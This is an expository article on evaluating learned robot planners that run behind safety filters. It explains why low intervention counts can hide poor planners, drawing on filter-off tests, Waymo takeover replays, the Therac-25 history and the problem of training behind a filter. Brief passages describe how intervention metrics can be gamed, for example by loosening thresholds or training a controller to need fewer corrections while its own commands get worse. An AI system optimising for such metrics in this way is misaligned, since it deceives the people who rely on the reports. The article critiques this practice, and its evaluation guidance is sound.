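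The researchers then subtracted a little reward each time the safety layer stopped the robot. A penalty of 0.01 didn't change how often the safety layer acted. With a penalty of 0.1, the planner learned to avoid interventions regardless of the effect on the task, and its performance collapsed.

A penalty for each intervention can be too small to change the planner's behavior, or so large that the planner avoids the task. Suppose reaching a button earns 1 point and a typical attempt triggers 12 interventions. A penalty of 0.01 points per intervention totals 0.12, so the attempt is still well worth making. A penalty of 0.1 totals 1.2, more than the reward, so the planner scores higher by staying away from the button. It could also learn a route that triggers fewer interventions, as the designer intended, but only if it finds that route before it learns to avoid the button.

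Thumm and colleagues therefore left the reward alone and added an earlier check. Each of the planner's actions lasts several time steps, but the safety layer normally checks only the next step followed by a stop. The new check tests the whole action followed by a stop. If the action fails, one method, proactive replacement, tries random actions until one passes, or uses a neutral action such as standing still if none does. The other, proactive projection, searches for a safe position near the planner's target, usually by shortening the movement.

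Replacement and projection were both tested on a simulated six-joint arm reaching for a target near a moving person. With the ordinary safety layer, the arm made a fail-safe stop on 2.5% of the planner's steps, and on up to 7.5% early in training. Either method reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. In the driving tasks, projection again removed most of the stops with a small loss of reward, but replacement helped less because its random search often failed to find a safe action.

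Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the penalty automatically to keep interventions below a chosen limit. It earned less reward than projection in the driving tasks. On the arm, it never produced a planner that both did the job and needed fewer stops, even after extensive tuning.

The tenfold drop is an improvement, because the robot brakes abruptly less often, but it isn't evidence of a better planner. The safety layer now makes some of its corrections by replacing the planner's command instead of triggering a fail-safe stop. These replacements are also interventions, but a log that records only fail-safe stops doesn't count them.

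People can deliberately lower the intervention rate without improving the planner. A team that gets a bonus for a low rate could send its robots on quiet routes, loosen the threshold for intervening, lower the top speed, or add a check before the point where logging starts. Some of these changes may be sensible for other reasons, which makes them easy to defend.

*Who Earns the Safety?* (Wang, 2026) reports a case where a controller needed less correction even though its own commands were worse. The controllers heated simulated buildings, and the safety limit was the permitted temperature range. Wang trained one small neural network to copy logged safe commands, and another of the same size partly to need less correction from its safety filter. The average correction was 0.259 for the second network, compared with 0.469 for the first. But the violations its commands would have caused without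 correction were higher, at 0.053 compared with 0.029 on the paper's scale, and average discomfort was 0.59 degrees compared with 0.10. The second network's training also rewarded saving energy, which may explain some of the worse results.

The same training worked better on another kind of model, a small simulated quantum circuit. The safety layer's corrections shrank by about a fifth, and the model's uncorrected commands became slightly safer. So training against interventions can improve a planner, but we can't tell whether it has from the size of the corrections.

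### Switching the filter off

The most direct evidence comes from running a robot with its filter turned off. Ahmed and Begum (2026) did this in *TAIL-Safe* with a Franka arm that had to pick up a particular sweet and, in a second task, put it in a bowl. They shifted objects by up to 5 centimetres and turned them by up to 30 degrees. Their filter steers the arm back whenever it predicts that the task will fail, so it covers more than safety. Every run succeeded with the filter on, with fewer than one recovery per run on average, but only about a fifth to a quarter of runs succeeded with it off.

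The real arm averaged fewer than one recovery per run, but each run lasted only about four seconds (80 steps at 20 steps a second). That amounts to more than 700 recoveries per hour of continuous picking.

The comparison clearly shows that the planner needed the filter, but it's harder to say how much. When the simulated arm picked up sweets with the filter on, it averaged 0.63 recoveries per run, so at least 37% of those runs must have succeeded without any. With the filter off, only 20% succeeded. The difference may be because the filtered runs had easier starting positions, or because the count of recoveries left out some corrections.

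*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) avoids this problem by pairing each run that uses the filter with one that doesn't. Both runs have the same task, object arrangement and random numbers feeding the planner, π0.5. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot pushed an object more than 5 millimetres when it should have left it alone, or pressed on something with more than 200 newtons.

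In 200 pairs of runs with and without the filter, on a set of longer household tasks, the filter changed only 4.9% of the planner's decisions. Yet the share of safe runs rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, because a single bad decision is enough to make a run unsafe. The filter made 50 unsafe runs safe and 3 safe runs unsafe, but the overall rate shows only the net gain. Task success fell from 88% to 83%.

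Bolla's filter can't yet work on a real robot because it copies the simulator's state and plays each candidate motion forward, which can take several seconds when the planner's first choice is unsafe. In testing, however, it can show whether the planner could have produced a safe motion instead, which an intervention count can't. π0.5 produces a somewhat different motion each time it runs on the same images. In 44% of the decisions where its first choice was unsafe, none of 64 attempts was safe. A planner that can produce safe motions but sometimes picks an unsafe one needs a different remedy from one that can't produce a safe motion in that situation.

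The result of a filter-off test depends on the test conditions. Borquez and Fisac trained a racing car's planner on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then tested it on tracks with sharp corners in both directions. With normal grip, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and in none with either filter. This shows that the planner can't handle unfamiliar corners, but it doesn't show how well the planner drives on tracks like those it was trained on.

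### Comparing what the planner proposed with what the robot did

Engineers can't switch off the filter on a robot in service, but they can have the robot record the planner's original command next to the one it carried out. They can then score the original commands as well as the robot's behaviour. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that many evaluations of safer planners measure only the robot's behaviour and don't score the proposed actions directly.

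The log should also name the layer that made each change, as Wang's figures show. The heating controllers had two layers, a barrier function and a guard that kept commands within the range found in logs of safe operation. For one larger network, the guard made 85% of the total correction. A developer could have greatly reduced that total by teaching the network to stay within the guard's range, without teaching it anything about the temperature limits that the barrier function enforced.

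The filter keeps returning the robot to safe states, so the log contains only the commands that the planner proposes from those states. Unlike a test with the filter off, the log can't show whether the planner would have recovered by itself or made things much worse if the filter had acted half a second later. When Wang removed the guard from one controller, the simulated heating system used 2.6 million kilowatt-hours, compared with about 590 with the guard on.

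### Replaying the moment of the override

Counterfactual replay tries to fill that gap by simulating what would have happened without the override. Simulation is necessary because the override stops the planner's action from being carried out, so its outcome is never observed. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that real driving gives only one outcome per episode, and the outcomes of other actions can't be observed.

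The best-documented large example is from Waymo's robotaxis in 2019, so it is weak evidence about the company's cars today, but the method still applies. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) replayed the occasions when a test driver took over. They started each simulation from the car's recorded position and motion, fed in the recorded sensor data, and let the driving software continue. They used the software version that had been in the car that day, because later versions incorporated lessons from the same incidents.

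Next, the researchers checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. An overlap didn't always mean there would have been a collision. For example, the software might start to slow for a pedestrian, and the test driver might see that the pedestrian isn't crossing, take over and speed up, so the car behind never has to brake. In the replay, Waymo's car does slow down, and the recorded car behind drives through it. A real driver would have braked, so in such cases the researchers replaced the recording with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a crash.

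In simulation, 29 of the takeovers led to contact and more than 99.9% did not. That implies more than 29,000 takeovers in 6.1 million miles, or at least one about every 210 miles. Most were routine. Treating every takeover as a prevented collision would therefore have made the software look over a thousand times as likely to hit something as the simulations suggest. Counting only the 18 real contacts would have understated the risk, because the simulated ones bring the total to 47.

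The weak point of these simulations is how they model other road users. *DRARL* (2025) warns that when a simulator replays recorded traffic, the other vehicles can't react to what the car does differently, and a planner trained that way may become more dangerous. Waymo's models of other road users do react, but they gave only one response to each situation, whereas real people vary in how fast they notice and brake. Schwall and colleagues call the results informative but not definitive. Waymo was also using its own models to evaluate its own cars.

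Replaying a drive with a safety layer running can also give the layer credit for avoiding a crash by luck. Terrosi and colleagues recorded each simulated drive without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived, then repeated it with the monitor running. An early false alarm could have delayed the car so that it never met the hazard, so they let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash.

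For a robot arm, replaying a second or two may show whether the gripper would have hit a glass, but not whether a person would have pulled back in time.

### Planted hazards and interrupted tasks

Staging hazards is faster than waiting for them to turn up. Robot B meets four hazards per 100 hours, so it would need 5,000 hours to meet 200. A test team could stage 200 in a few days, using padded dummies, boxes left in the way and objects that roll across the floor. B's planner would get about 100 of them wrong and its safety layer would miss about 50 of those, so B's low intervention rate would no longer suggest that its planner is competent.

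Because the team knows where every hazard is, it can count the missed interventions, which an ordinary log leaves out. The test should include hazards that were in neither the planner's nor the safety layer's training data. When Tabbara and colleagues replaced familiar obstacles with new ones in a block-moving task, the collision rate with their camera-based filter rose from 26% to 52%. In a wiping task, they found that the robot touched both forbidden and permitted objects more often, which they took as a sign that the filter was intervening less. A falling intervention rate can therefore mean that the safety layer is failing to detect unfamiliar hazards.

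Tests with planted hazards are also biased, because the team chooses which hazards to plant. The measured failure rate applies to that mix of hazards, not to a normal working day. Estimating the daily risk requires finding out how often each kind of hazard occurs.

A competent planner should also be able to continue its task after an override, and *Intervention-Robust VLA* aims to train this ability. An overall success rate can hide a failure to recover. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and the safety layer interrupts 100 of them. If the robot finishes 880 of the 900 uninterrupted tasks but only 40 of the 100 interrupted ones, its overall success rate is still 92%.

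The interrupted tasks were probably harder to begin with, so part of that gap comes from task difficulty rather than the planner. Researchers can check this by interrupting some easy tasks on purpose, pausing the arm or moving it a few centimetres at random moments. If the planner often fails after that too, the interruptions themselves are causing failures.

### What to report

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much safety a monitor adds, how much hazard remains with it in place, and how much it reduces performance. Bolla's household tasks provide rough equivalents of these measures. The filter raised the share of safe runs by 23.5 percentage points, but 6% of runs were still unsafe and task success fell by 5 points.

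Those measures describe the safety layer more than the planner. A claim that the planner itself is competent needs at least the following.

| Figure | Why the intervention rate isn't enough without it |
|---|---|
| Hazardous encounters, counted independently of the safety layer | A quiet site lowers the rate |
| Unsafe commands per encounter, before any correction | This is the planner's own error rate |
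| Interventions by class and by layer, split into warranted, spurious and undecided | Early corrections can replace stops without reducing the total |
| Missed interventions, from planted hazards or independent sensors | A layer that misses more logs less |
| Safe runs with and without the filter, in matched pairs, with the numbers fixed and broken | The filter may be doing most of the work |
| Task success overall, with the filter off, and after an intervention | A timid planner can have a very low rate |
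| Versions and thresholds of the planner and every safety layer | A change of settings can look like progress |

Each figure also needs its raw count. If a small company can't afford all of this for every release, matched runs with and without the filter probably give the most information for the money, because they measure the planner directly and developers can automate them in simulation.

### The case for watching the trend

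The intervention rate is still worth recording because it takes almost no effort to collect, covers every hour of real operation, and reflects situations that nobody thought to simulate. If only the planner changes, most of the other terms in the formula should stay roughly constant, so a lower rate over enough hours most likely means a better planner.

A rise in the intervention rate also gives staff a reason to investigate, even if they don't know the true error rate. If a warehouse's rate doubles in a week, something has changed, whether it's a planner update, a dirty camera or a new shelf that sticks out into the aisle.

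A fall in the intervention rate needs more careful interpretation, because the share of errors that the safety layer catches depends on which errors the planner makes. Terrosi and colleagues tested five successive versions of their driving network with the same monitor. In heavier vehicle traffic, the network alone crashed 0.69 times per kilometre in the second version and 0.51 times in the last. The crashes that the monitor prevented fell from about 0.52 per kilometre to 0.31. The car with its monitor therefore crashed 18% more often in the last version than in the second, although a chart of the other two rates would have suggested excellent progress.

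The network had learned to handle many of the situations that the monitor was good at catching, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor couldn't stop. The share of crashes the monitor prevented dropped from 75% to 60%, and actual crashes increased at all four traffic levels in the study. If the monitor had still worked as well as it had with the second version, the last version would have averaged about 0.11 crashes per kilometre instead of 0.17.

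The planner was a very poor driver, crashing every kilometre or two without its monitor, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that the effect is common in real vehicles. The last version with its monitor also crashed less than the first. Still, their result shows that the catch rate can't be treated as a constant. They conclude that developers have to test the planner and the monitor together after every change to the planner, which takes much more work than testing each separately. Repeating an old set of planted hazards won't be enough, because an improved planner may pass all of them and still fail in situations that nobody has tested.

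## How can a safety layer hide a poor planner?

If a safety layer prevents every collision, the robot has a perfect collision record, even if its planner would have caused a collision on every run. A robot whose planner avoids obstacles by itself has the same record.

*Intervention-Robust VLA*, from November 2026, reports the clearest experiment on this. A real Franka arm had two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a small drawer, with an obstacle always on the direct path. The researchers trained two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations of each task and ran each version 20 times. The filter was a barrier function built like AEGIS.

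In the ordinary demonstrations, people took the direct path. Obstacles were on the table but never in the way, so the planner did not learn to avoid them. Two other training sets each kept 50 of these demonstrations and replaced the other 150. For the "varied paths" set, people reached the goal by curved or sideways routes with no obstacle present. For the "avoidance" set, an obstacle blocked the way, and people went over it or around either side.

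| Training and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer | Collision-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% | 0% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Varied paths, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% | 100% |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 100% |

The middle four columns give the share of runs in which the robot finished its job, whether or not it hit the obstacle. The ordinary planners collided in all 80 of their unfiltered runs. With the filter on, none of the planners collided in 240 runs, so by the rule of three the collision rate under these conditions is probably below about 1.3%. This is good evidence about the filter but no evidence about the planners, because a planner that finished the sponge job once in 20 attempts scored the same 100% as one that finished it 15 times,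 and a planner that never moved the arm would have done so too.

The researchers then switched the filter off for the better-trained versions of π0.5 on the sponge job. The planner trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80% of runs, and the one trained on avoidance did so in 65%. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. With the filter on, both planners avoided collisions in every run, even with unfamiliar obstacles.

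With the filter on, neither planner had a collision in any run of the sponge job. Without it, the ordinary planner collided in every run, and the planner trained on varied paths collided in about a fifth of them. The filter's safety gain, a term from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, was therefore 100 percentage points for the ordinary planner and 20 for the other.

Task success isn't a reliable measure of how much a planner relies on its filter either. With the filter on, the avoidance-trained planner finished the sponge job in 75% of runs, against 65% for the planner trained on varied paths, but with the filter off it collided more often. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so both differences could be chance. Even so, the two rankings need not agree, because success with the filter on depends partly on how well a planner continues after a correction has pushed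 it into unfamiliar positions, while the collision rate with the filter off depends on how often it needs correcting. A developer who chose by filtered success alone could pick the planner that relies more on its filter.

### When the robot also does its job

Anyone who looked at the ordinary planners' low success rates would at least have seen a sign of trouble. But a filter can also raise the success rate, which makes both scores look good.

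*Your Model Already Knows* gives an example from simulation. In one group of tasks, with a stationary obstacle close to the target, the planner π0.5 completed 51% of runs without a filter and had a collision in 95%. With the paper's filter, it completed 87% and had a collision in 10%. The share of runs that were both complete and collision-free rose from 5% to 81%. Anyone who saw only the filtered robot would probably think its planner was careful and capable, even though the planner rarely completed a run without a collision on its own. In a group of longer tasks, however, the filter cut the completion rate from 58.5% to 49%.

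*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts every run into one of four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. On the sponge job, the ordinary π0.5 planner had 6 unsafe successes and 14 unsafe failures without the filter, and 1 safe success and 19 safe failures with it. These outcomes are much more informative than a collision score, but they describe the planner and filter together, so a safe success counts the same whether the planner steered around the obstacle or the filter did.

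Success scores can hide poor planners even without a filter. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found an average success rate of 94.7% but an average safety rate of 68.3% across 18 planners on one set of simulated tasks. On a set of household tasks, the planner with the highest success rate came sixth of nine for safety. If a company buys that planner because of its success rate and then adds a filter, the robot may work well, but the company won't know how much the robot depends on the filter.

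### The Therac-20's blown fuses

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, shows what can happen when a layer that hid faults is removed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the history from lawsuits and regulators' files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company had built its predecessor, the Therac-20, which treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. A computer made the Therac-20 more convenient to use, but the machine could work without one and kept its own hardware protection. Independent circuits monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks checked the equipment's position.

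AECL designed the later Therac-25 around its computer. The company reused some of the Therac-20's software and decided not to duplicate all of its hardware protection. Eleven machines went into use, and they delivered six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

Investigators traced two of these, both in Tyler, Texas, to a fault that the Therac-20 also had. An operator who had entered X-ray mode by mistake could move the cursor back up and change it to electron mode. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator finished the correction within that time, part of the program did not register the change. The screen showed electron mode and the equipment moved into position for electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings, which were far too strong. AECL reproduced the fault and measured a dose of about 25,000 rads, compared with around 200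 in a normal treatment. Both Tyler patients died, one within three weeks.

After the second Therac-25 accident in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, wondered whether the centre's Therac-20 had the same fault. The centre used the machine for teaching, and whenever a new class started, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, shutting it down sometimes three times a week. Then the trouble stopped for months. Borger found that new students made many kinds of typing mistake and corrected them in unusual ways. Some of those corrections triggered the same software fault as in the Therac-25, but the Therac-20's hardware kept the beam from turning on.

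In robotics terms, each blown fuse was a warranted intervention. Fuses had been blowing for as long as the centre had owned the machine, but nobody had linked this to the software, because it hurt no one and seemed to depend on who was at the keyboard. The connection was found only after two deaths on another machine and then two months of experiments.

AECL was badly placed to find it sooner. Its quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, yet it gave, without justification, a probability of 4 in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode. The manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that this meant hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a fault would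 show only that faults occurred less than about once in 900 hours.

Besides the removal of the hardware interlocks, Leveson and Turner blame poor software engineering, unrealistic risk estimates and AECL's failure to follow up early reports. A different software fault caused another of the overdoses, so restoring the Therac-20's interlocks might not have prevented all six.

The Therac-25's software was written by hand by one programmer, unlike a neural network, but the same reasoning applies to a learned planner because it doesn't depend on how the controller was made. Nobody had found all of the controller's faults, separate hardware blocked the harm they would have done, and the lack of injuries made the controller look sound. Leveson and Turner apply the lessons to any system in which a computer controls something dangerous. A learned planner is a harder case in one respect, because engineers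 could trace the Therac fault to particular lines of code and correct them, while a fault in a learned planner may not be located in any specific part of it.

Robot developers can also remove a layer without meaning to. They might install a planner on a new arm with weaker force limits, take down the fence around an existing arm, or mute the onboard sensors, as in Nvidia's forklift example. Each change exposes people to planner errors that the old setup kept from harming them. Leveson (2017) writes in *The Therac-25* that engineers in many industries still replace hardware backups with software, and that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

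### How the masking lasts

Leveson and Turner quote a medical physicist who thought the excellent safety record of earlier accelerators had made the profession complacent. A clean record is weak evidence about a planner, even when the fleet is fairly large. Suppose 20 robots each work 4,000 hours a year, their planner issues one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, and the safety layer misses one in 1,000 of those commands. The fleet then averages 0.08 accidents a year and has a 92% chance of a year without one.

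Suppose an update makes the planner ten times worse. The fleet still has about a 45% chance of a year without an accident, so its managers could easily conclude that the update was harmless. Warranted interventions would rise from about 80 a year to 800, which the managers ought to notice. But if workers reaching through light curtains also cause 50,000 stops a year, managers who look only at the total will see an increase of 1.4%.

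More training on the same job can make a planner worse. In driving simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, the network's third version crashed 32% more often than its second in the lightest traffic without the safety monitor. With the monitor running, it crashed 70% more often, because the monitor also caught a smaller share of its errors. A safety layer can therefore hide some regressions and amplify others, and nobody can predict which will happen after a given update.

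Failures are harder to uncover when a robot has several protective layers and people judge each layer by the same lack of injuries. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 hazardous encounters with people. The planner mishandles 500, and the safety filter catches 450 of those. In 45 of the remaining 50, the person steps back in time. In the other five, the arm touches someone, but its force limit prevents injury.

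Nobody gets hurt in the 10,000 encounters, so the planner's developers and the filter's developers can both say that their system has never injured anyone, even though the filter misses one unsafe command in ten. If a manager then raises the arm's speed limit because the filter seems perfect, the next 10,000 encounters could include five injuries. If the robot moves to a building full of visitors who don't know to step back, there could be 50 contacts instead of five. A contact sensor would have revealed the filter's misses if somebody had counted light touches as well as injuries.

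Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes a similar pattern in the capsizing of a passenger ferry at Zeebrugge. People in different parts of the business made separate decisions about loads, passenger numbers, docking and schedules, each trying to save money or time. None of them could see how the others' decisions had affected the ship's defences. Rasmussen argues that several major accidents of the period came from such gradual drift under commercial pressure, not from independent failures coinciding. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, likewise traces several disasters to mistakes people made long before any emergency was recognisable.

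A robot company can drift the same way. One team loosens the filter because it rarely finds a real hazard, another raises the speed because the filter has prevented every collision, and a third stops repainting the floor markings. Each team can cite the same clean record, and each change looks harmless as long as the other protections hold.

### When the planner and the layer fail together

The fleet calculation assumed that the safety layer is just as likely to catch an unsafe command whatever caused it. With one unsafe command per 1,000 hours and one miss per 1,000 demands, the robot fails dangerously at a rate of

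10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or once in a million hours. But suppose that 5% of the unsafe commands come from a perception error that also blinds the layer. For example, both might mistake a glass door for open space. The layer misses all of those commands and one in 1,000 of the rest, so the rate becomes

10⁻³ × (0.05 + 0.95 × 10⁻³) ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or about once in 20,000 hours. That is about 50 times as often.

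The 5% is only an assumption, but much smaller shares also matter. If one unsafe command in 1,000 has a cause that also keeps the layer from catching it, the accident rate still doubles. With the 5% share, making the layer ten times better at catching all other unsafe commands lowers the rate only from about 51 to 50 failures per million hours. Reducing the share from 5% to 1% lowers it to about 11.

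Ordinary tests can easily miss the problem. If a team plants 3,000 hazards in plain view, the layer will miss about three, which confirms the figure of one in 1,000. But on real demands from this planner, it misses about one in 20, because some of them occur when the layer can't see the hazard. At one demand per 1,000 hours, the robots would need to run for about 60,000 hours without a miss before the team could rule out a rate that high.

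In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, the planner and the filter seem to have used the same two cameras. The planner received their colour images, while the filter ran a separate object detector on the images and used the depth readings to locate the obstacle. Separate networks are less likely to misread a scene in the same way, but a dirty lens or a box blocking the view could affect both. The experiment's perfect collision score doesn't show how often this would happen, because the researchers put a visible obstacle in the way every time.

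*Your Model Already Knows* ties the filter more closely to the planner, using the planner's own attention to tell the target from the obstacles. The filter reads a single attention head, one of many parts of the network that weigh which areas of an image matter. According to the paper, the filter's effectiveness depends on the planner's quality, and a weaker planner would probably produce more erratic attention. If so, the filter would be least reliable for the planners that most need it.

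The paper's measurements suggest that the filter gets its worst information in the runs where the planner is already going wrong. The researchers recorded attention during 80 runs of longer tasks, 44 successful and 36 failed, without using it to control the robot. Early on, attention was more concentrated on the correct object in successful runs. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful one would have the higher reading about 89% of the time. The researchers present this difference as a useful warning signal, which it could be.

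As a sensible precaution, the design exempts an object from the list of obstacles only if the planner's attention is clearly stronger on that object than on any other. Otherwise, it treats everything in the scene as an obstacle. This should deal with weak or scattered attention, but it doesn't help when the planner's attention is firmly on the wrong object.

Using different sensors is the usual remedy, and a good one, but it doesn't make failures independent. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor had its own laser sensor, yet its catch rate fell as the network improved. Some situations are hard for both the planner and the safety layer, such as a vehicle that pulls out too late for anyone to brake in time. Developers can test for shared failures directly by dimming the lights, covering a camera or placing a glass panel in the robot's path, then checking the planner's command and the layer's response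 in the same trial.

### If the robot is safe, does the planner matter?

An engineer could reply that a poor planner doesn't matter if the safety layer makes up for it, because the people near a robot care whether it hurts them, not which component prevented the injury. The robot as a whole could still be safe, just as a car with a careless driver and excellent automatic brakes might be.

Leveson and Turner's work gives this reply some support. They insist that safety is a quality of the whole system and not of its software, and by that standard the Therac-20 was protected against the fault that killed patients on its successor, the Therac-25. AECL relied on the same idea when it repaired the Therac-25, adding hardware that cut off the beam after a single abnormally strong pulse, independently of the software. Ed Miller, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote that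 the agency couldn't be certain all the dangerous software faults had been found, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic results.

A poor planner can reasonably be tolerated behind a safety layer if a team has tested the planner, layer, robot and workplace together against the hazards they will meet, and all four stay the same. The layer must also cover every serious way the planner could cause harm, and its interventions must themselves be safe. An arm that sorts parcels inside a locked cage may well meet these conditions, and its planner's mistakes would mostly waste time.

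A safety layer's protection can fail when the planner, the robot or the type of risk changes. A new planner may make errors that the old layer doesn't catch, as happened in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations. The same planner on another robot may lose the protection it depended on, as happened with the Therac software. A collision filter won't stop a household robot from putting the wrong pills in someone's pillbox, so a perfect collision record is irrelevant to that risk.

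A robot's collision record doesn't show how well its planner avoids collisions, because the safety layer may have prevented them. A company can report that its robot had no collisions in a year. To claim from that record that the planner has learned to avoid collisions, or that the safety layer could now be less strict, it also needs evidence from the planner's own commands. Claims about a planner trained behind a safety layer need the same evidence, because the layer may block mistakes before the planner can learn from their consequences.

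Even someone who cares only about the whole robot usually has to study the planner, because low accident rates take so long to confirm. Showing directly that a robot fails less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours without a failure, or more than 37 years for the fleet of 20. Testing the planner and the layer separately is much faster. About 3,000 hours without an unsafe command would support the planner's figure of one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, and 3,000 hazards without a miss would support the layer's figure of one miss per 1,000 demands. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the planner and the layer fail independently, and the developers can't check that without finding out what the planner gets wrong and whether the layer can detect it.

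## What does a planner learn when it is trained behind a safety layer?

A planner trained behind a safety layer learns to do its job with that layer in place, and it may never learn which of its commands were dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards actions that turn out well, so the planner has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. Developers often put a safety layer between the planner and the robot to prevent damage during these trials. But the robot then never carries out the worst commands, so the planner never observes their results.

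### Two commands with the same result

The robot in the earlier example is 0.2 metres from a wall, and a barrier function limits it to 0.4 metres per second. It moves at 0.4 whether the planner commands 0.5 or 5. Everything that follows is the same, including the reward, so nothing in the training data shows that 5 was the worse command. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

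The problem grows when a command has several parts. Suppose the filter limits both forward and sideways speed to 0.4. Any command that exceeds both limits, whether 0.5 forward and 0.6 sideways or 5 and 3, becomes 0.4 and 0.4, so the planner loses information about both directions at once.

Many training methods use a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect after a given command in a given situation. The training program then adjusts the planner's commands to raise the critic's estimate. An accurate critic gives every command above 0.4 metres per second the same value, so small changes to a command in that range don't raise the estimate. If the best speed at this spot is 0.3 and the planner currently commands 5, the training program has no signal to lower the command. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

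### Part of the world or part of the planner

One way to set up the training is to treat the filter as part of the environment, like friction. The learning method then needs no changes, and the critic evaluates the planner's commands as they were before the filter changed them.

Alternatively, they can treat the filter as the planner's last step. The critic then scores only the safe commands that the robot carries out, and the training program works backwards through the filter to calculate how changing the original command would change the safe one. This avoids the flat critic, but the filter itself is flat above 0.4. Its output rises with the command up to that point and then stays constant, so a small change to a command above 0.4 doesn't change the safe command.

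Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable score is the same either way. For some methods, which choose actions partly at random and estimate the value of situations instead of individual actions, the training updates are also identical. But the choice matters for planners that output one definite command.

In four simulated tasks (balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and heating a building), treating the filter as part of the world usually worked better than putting it inside the planner when neither approach included a remedy for aliasing. Several runs with the filter inside the planner never settled on a good solution. The likely reason is that a learned critic is never perfectly accurate, so it keeps some slope where it should be flat, while the filter's slope there is exactly zero.

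The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the square of the correction. With a weight of 1, the penalty is (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 for the command of 0.5 and (5 − 0.4)² = 21.16 for the command of 5, so training now favors the slower command. A fixed penalty for each intervention, which Thumm and colleagues found hard to set, would be the same for both.

With the filter inside the planner, developers can penalise each correction directly, but the penalty only brings the command down to the boundary at 0.4. Markgraf and colleagues therefore added another critic that predicts future penalties, which can move the command further inside the safe range. On every task, one of these two versions did at least as well as the penalised planner with the filter in the world, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

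For one method with random actions, penalties improved the results on three tasks but slightly worsened them on the obstacle task. The shortest safe route there runs close to the obstacles, so a planner that keeps its distance has to travel further.

### What happens when the filter comes off

Developers working with a team of robots have a practical reason to remove the filter after training. A joint filter has to check every pair of robots, and the number of pairs grows from 3 for 3 robots to 190 for 20. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that a check for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands. The filter also requires every robot's position and intended action. The paper's planner takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and can work from what each robot senses nearby.

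They simulated disc-shaped robots in a 10-metre-square arena with two or four round obstacles. The robots started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side, so they all met in the middle. A barrier-function filter prevented every collision during training, and the researchers then tested the planners without it. The table gives results for robots with momentum that trained in groups of three among four obstacles. The 16-robot tests used two obstacles, and the planners received no further training for them.

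| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Robots reaching their goal, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots | Robots reaching their goal, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Learning from executed actions | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| SAC plus distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Executed actions plus distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
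| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |

SAC, a standard method with a critic, was trained here with the filter treated as part of the environment. Its planner brought every robot to its goal but collided in nearly every episode. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the collisions to action aliasing, meaning that the critic was trained on reckless commands that led to good results because the filter corrected them before the robots carried them out.

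Learning from executed actions avoids that mistake. The training program records what the robots did after correction, estimates the value of only those actions, and teaches the planner to copy them, giving more weight to the ones that turned out well. If the planner commanded 5 and the filter allowed 0.4, the planner learns from the 0.4. This method cut the collision rate from 98.3% to 8.0% with three robots, but with 16 robots every episode still had a collision.

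The filter stepped in before a robot could enter the margin around an obstacle or another robot, so the training data contained few or no states inside the margin and hardly any examples of how to get out. Without the filter, a small error can take a robot there. Removing the filter can therefore put the robot in positions its planner has never seen, as the filter itself did in the experiments by Römer and colleagues.

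To supply the missing situations, the researchers placed simulated robots within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or another robot, heading towards it, and calculated what the filter would do if a simple controller tried to drive on to the goal. They then trained the planner to reproduce the filter's output, a method called distillation. No robot has to carry out a dangerous action, because the filter's response can be calculated for a made-up position.

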